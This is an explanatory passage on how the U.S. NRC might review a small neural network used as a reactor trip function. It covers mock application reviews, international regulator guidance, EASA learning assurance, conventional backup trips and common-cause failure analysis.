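The NRC and two national laboratories have rehearsed the review of an AI application. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how Argonne prepared a mock submission and Sandia developed a way to evaluate it. The application monitors equipment that purifies liquid sodium in an Argonne test facility for advanced reactors. It compares sensor readings with a physics-based model, then uses probabilities to rank the faults that could explain any differences.

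The evaluation has two steps. Reviewers first check whether the submission is ready by rating its performance, bias and robustness, transparency, security, and usability, each on a four-level scale. For performance, a system is at Level 2 if it has been tested on a broad benchmark and at Level 3 if it has been tested on its specific task. Level 4 requires tests with the end user and strong estimates of uncertainty. If the only evidence for a model were its score on the critical heat flux benchmark, it would be at Level 2.

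The trip network would be harder to place on the transparency scale, which runs from "black box" to "accurate mental model". A developer might prove that the network's estimate never rises with heat flux, but no engineer could explain what each weight contributes. Reviewers would have to decide how much such a proof counts when nobody has a mental model.

In the second step, the reviewers evaluate safety in detail and request more information. They asked how the developers had divided the data between training and testing, how they had verified the physics-based components, what happened when they removed a faulty sensor, and how the accuracy varied with each input. For the trip network, reviewers would also need to ask about combinations of inputs, such as low flow with high heat flux.

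Vilim and colleagues concluded that applicants can be more thorough if they know the criteria in advance, and that the required accuracy should depend on how errors affect the system's safety. The error limits for the trip network follow this principle because they come from the margin between the setpoint and the point where boiling breaks down. But the exercise doesn't settle how to review a trip function, because the mock application contained no neural network and did not shut anything down.

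The team expected to publish its report in early 2026. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a review of the draft on March 12, 2026, but it is unclear whether the final version has been published.

### Precedents from monitoring equipment

Dennis also points to two older evaluations of machine learning as a basis for reviewing modern uses: an NRC document (accession number ML003734509) and the report NUREG/CR-6895. Both concern monitoring sensors while a plant is running, which can show whether a sensor has drifted and needs calibration.

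Such monitoring can affect a reactor trip indirectly. If the software wrongly accepts a flow sensor that reads 5 percentage points too high, a trip channel that uses the sensor will overestimate the flow. But the software does not decide whether to trip the reactor, and technicians can calibrate the sensor by hand if they doubt the result. The precedents are therefore more useful for questions about data and uncertainty than for deciding how reliable a neural network must be if it makes the trip decision.

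Newer NRC work is similar in scope. One report evaluates an anomaly detector that learns from sensor readings in normal operation and alerts staff when equipment behaves differently. A trip network can't be trained that way because it has to detect accidents.

*Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes an approach in which scrutiny depends on how important the equipment is to safety, what the monitoring is for, how serious a failure would be, and how mature the technology is. The approach is for monitoring, but by the same logic a neural trip function would rank near the top for importance, seriousness and novelty. In May 2026, the NRC was still developing a framework for evaluating machine learning in condition monitoring.

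### What three regulators think of testing AI

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC), addresses protection functions more directly. It classifies AI systems by how autonomous they are and how serious their failure would be. It gives AI-optimised protection algorithms as an example of the most demanding class, where failure could seriously affect safety and there may be too little time for a person to check the output. In that class, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to make up for its failure.

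The regulators doubt that testing can show that AI works properly. They argue that the number of internal states grows rapidly with complexity, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They add that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

The argument about internal states is much weaker for the invented network, which is small enough to run on every input that 12-bit converters can produce. Statistical testing can also put an upper limit on the channel's failure probability, but only if the operational profile and the physics code are right, so the regulators have good reason to want other evidence.

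The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators would not oblige the others to accept the same system. But the paper supports starting from existing standards. It lists the 1987 edition of IEEE 1008 among its relevant documents and says developers can use ordinary lifecycle standards for the parts of an AI system that are ordinary software. This is consistent with testing the inference code conventionally and looking for new methods only for the weights.

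### Justifying new criteria under the existing guide

The most direct route is for the applicant to apply under Regulatory Guide 1.171, identify each part of the guide or IEEE 1008 that doesn't work for the network, explain why, and propose an alternative that serves the same purpose. The joint paper recommends a similar gap analysis for an AI system in a control room.

This route is available now, and the reviewer can judge the evidence for a specific network. An argument that depends on the network having only four inputs and 369 weights might convince the reviewer, even though it would be useless for a network with a million weights. Dennis reports that early meetings and draft topical reports have helped in AI reviews. A topical report presents a method that many later applications can cite. A developer could therefore ask the NRC to approve the testing method once, then apply it to each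 retrained network.

The disadvantage is that nobody has set a standard for comparison. One applicant might plant 20 faults and require a 0.9 probability of detecting each, while another plants 10 and accepts 0.7. A reviewer could prefer the first plan but would struggle to explain why it was sufficient. The outcome would depend on the reviewer even more than it does for conventional software.

A trial before the formal application could reduce this uncertainty. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* reports that industry representatives asked the NRC to consider regulatory sandboxes for AI in safety-related applications, where developers and the regulator could work through the difficulties together. Britain's nuclear regulator has already piloted a sandbox. For the trip function, a developer could submit a network with several planted faults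 and see whether the proposed tests and the reviewers' questions revealed them.

### Writing general guidance first

The NRC could instead write general AI guidance before it accepts a neural safety function. Developers would then know what to prepare, and reviewers would be more likely to reach the same decision. One document on testing for rare events could also serve many of the 71 guides.

A universal guide would have to cover both a trip channel and a program that searches maintenance records. A rule that suits both may require little more than systematic testing. If the NRC wrote detailed rules, they might also become outdated quickly or discourage methods invented later.

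A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) contains guidance that is general but still useful to a tester. Under its approach, called learning assurance, the developer still verifies the ordinary code in the usual way. Structural coverage has little meaning for the trained model, so the developer instead provides evidence that the data represent the operating domain, that the training process was controlled, that the model performs well on new data and stays stable under small changes, and that the installed version still meets its requirements.

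Most of this evidence resembles the data coverage, independent tests and back-to-back comparisons that a developer could use for the trip network. The NRC could adopt a similar structure and add a nuclear supplement covering which accidents to consider and how to treat errors in the physics code. Copying the approach without the supplement would be risky, because an aircraft crew can often take over from a failed system, while a reactor may need to trip within seconds.

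### Keeping networks out of safety functions

The most cautious choice is to exclude neural networks from safety functions, at least for now. The CNSC, ONR and NRC paper supports using technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can understand how it might fail. It also warns that some failures could have consequences so serious that AI would be very hard to justify. The invented function would lose very little without the network, because a lookup table could replace it.

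A permanent ban is harder to defend. The two-neuron network described earlier only calculates the difference between two numbers. A programmer could write the same calculation in one line, so it would make no sense to forbid it just because it is written as a network. Learned numbers are not new either, since engineers already fit formulas for critical heat flux to measurements. A better rule would require the developer to show that the learned part is small enough to check thoroughly and that no simpler method would work as well.

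Even if the NRC banned neural networks from trip functions, AI could still affect safety. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses turbine maintenance and recommends doing less of it. The turbine might then trip more often, and each trip would shut down the reactor and place another demand on the protection system. The NRC would therefore still have to consider how networks elsewhere in the plant could make trips more frequent.

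### Letting a simple function limit the network

A compromise is to install the network with a conventional system that restricts its outputs to limit harm. The joint paper suggests this approach so that trust depends on the whole system instead of the AI component. If every permitted output is safe, an unexpected error by the network matters much less.

A trip function has only two outputs, and "no trip" is unsafe during an accident. The developer therefore needs a second source of trip signals. Suppose a simple formula can estimate the boiling ratio to within 0.40 in either direction, while the network meets its usual limits of 0.10 too high and 0.20 too low. Ignoring sensor errors, four arrangements would perform as follows:

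| Arrangement | Certain to trip below this ratio | The same, if the network never signals a trip | May trip needlessly up to this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone, setpoint 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Either can trip, formula setpoint 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Both must agree, formula setpoint 1.40 | 1.00 | Never trips | 1.50 |
| Either can trip, formula setpoint 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

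If either the formula or the network can trip the reactor and the formula's setpoint is 1.40, the fuel is protected even when the network fails completely. The network adds some margin, but the formula still causes all its needless trips. Requiring both to agree avoids many of those trips, but a faulty network could then block a necessary one. Lowering the formula's setpoint to 1.00 also avoids needless trips, but the formula might then respond only after boiling has broken down.

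Different numbers would not remove this conflict. To protect the fuel without the network, the formula has to trip the reactor whenever its own reading does not rule out danger, and the network must not be able to cancel that trip. The network can therefore reduce needless trips only by taking on part of the safety function, and its developer then needs strong evidence that it works.

### What common-cause failure policy demands of the backup

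The fourth arrangement may still be acceptable because, if a shared software defect causes the loss of every channel, the NRC lets an applicant analyse the plant's response with realistic assumptions instead of the worst-case ones used for ordinary equipment failures. If the formula's error in a typical accident is 0.10, it would trip the reactor at a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10, not 0.60. Some fuel might overheat briefly, and the applicant would have to show that the consequences stayed within the limits for such an event.

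For each accident in the analysis, the engineers assume that all four network channels fail together and check whether something else shuts the reactor down in time. A simple low-flow trip would detect a seized pump, and a low-pressure trip would detect a valve stuck open. If a control rod moves slowly out of the core, flow and pressure may stay normal while the power rises, so the plant would need a high-power trip as well.

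Simple trips are weakest when several quantities are moderately abnormal at once. Suppose the flow is 88 per cent, the heat flux 108 per cent and the pressure slightly low. Each may stay within its own limit, although together they bring the ratio close to 1. Calculating the ratio is most useful in these conditions, so the applicant should look hardest there for a gap in the backup. The formula in the table would cover these conditions because it combines the same quantities.

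The backup also must not share the defect that disables the network. Suppose the network channels fail together on 1 demand in 10,000 and the backup fails on 1 in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the network and backup both fail on 1 demand in 10 million. But if they share flow sensors, and a calibration mistake defeats both on 1 demand in 100,000, they fail together about 100 times as often.

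A developer should therefore look for anything the network and the formula share, including sensors, signal converters, processors and the physics code. It would be easy to make the mistake of deriving the formula from the same code used to train the network. If that code overestimates the ratio at low pressure, both the network and the formula will too. Fitting the formula directly to experiments would give better protection, although the network and the formula may still depend on the same measurements.

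Using one network at many plants creates a wider form of common-cause failure, which the three regulators also mention. If 20 reactors run the same weights and operators at one plant find a fault in them, the same function immediately becomes suspect at all 20. Adequate backups might give the operators time to retrain and retest the network. Without such backups, the regulator could have to consider shutting down all 20 reactors.
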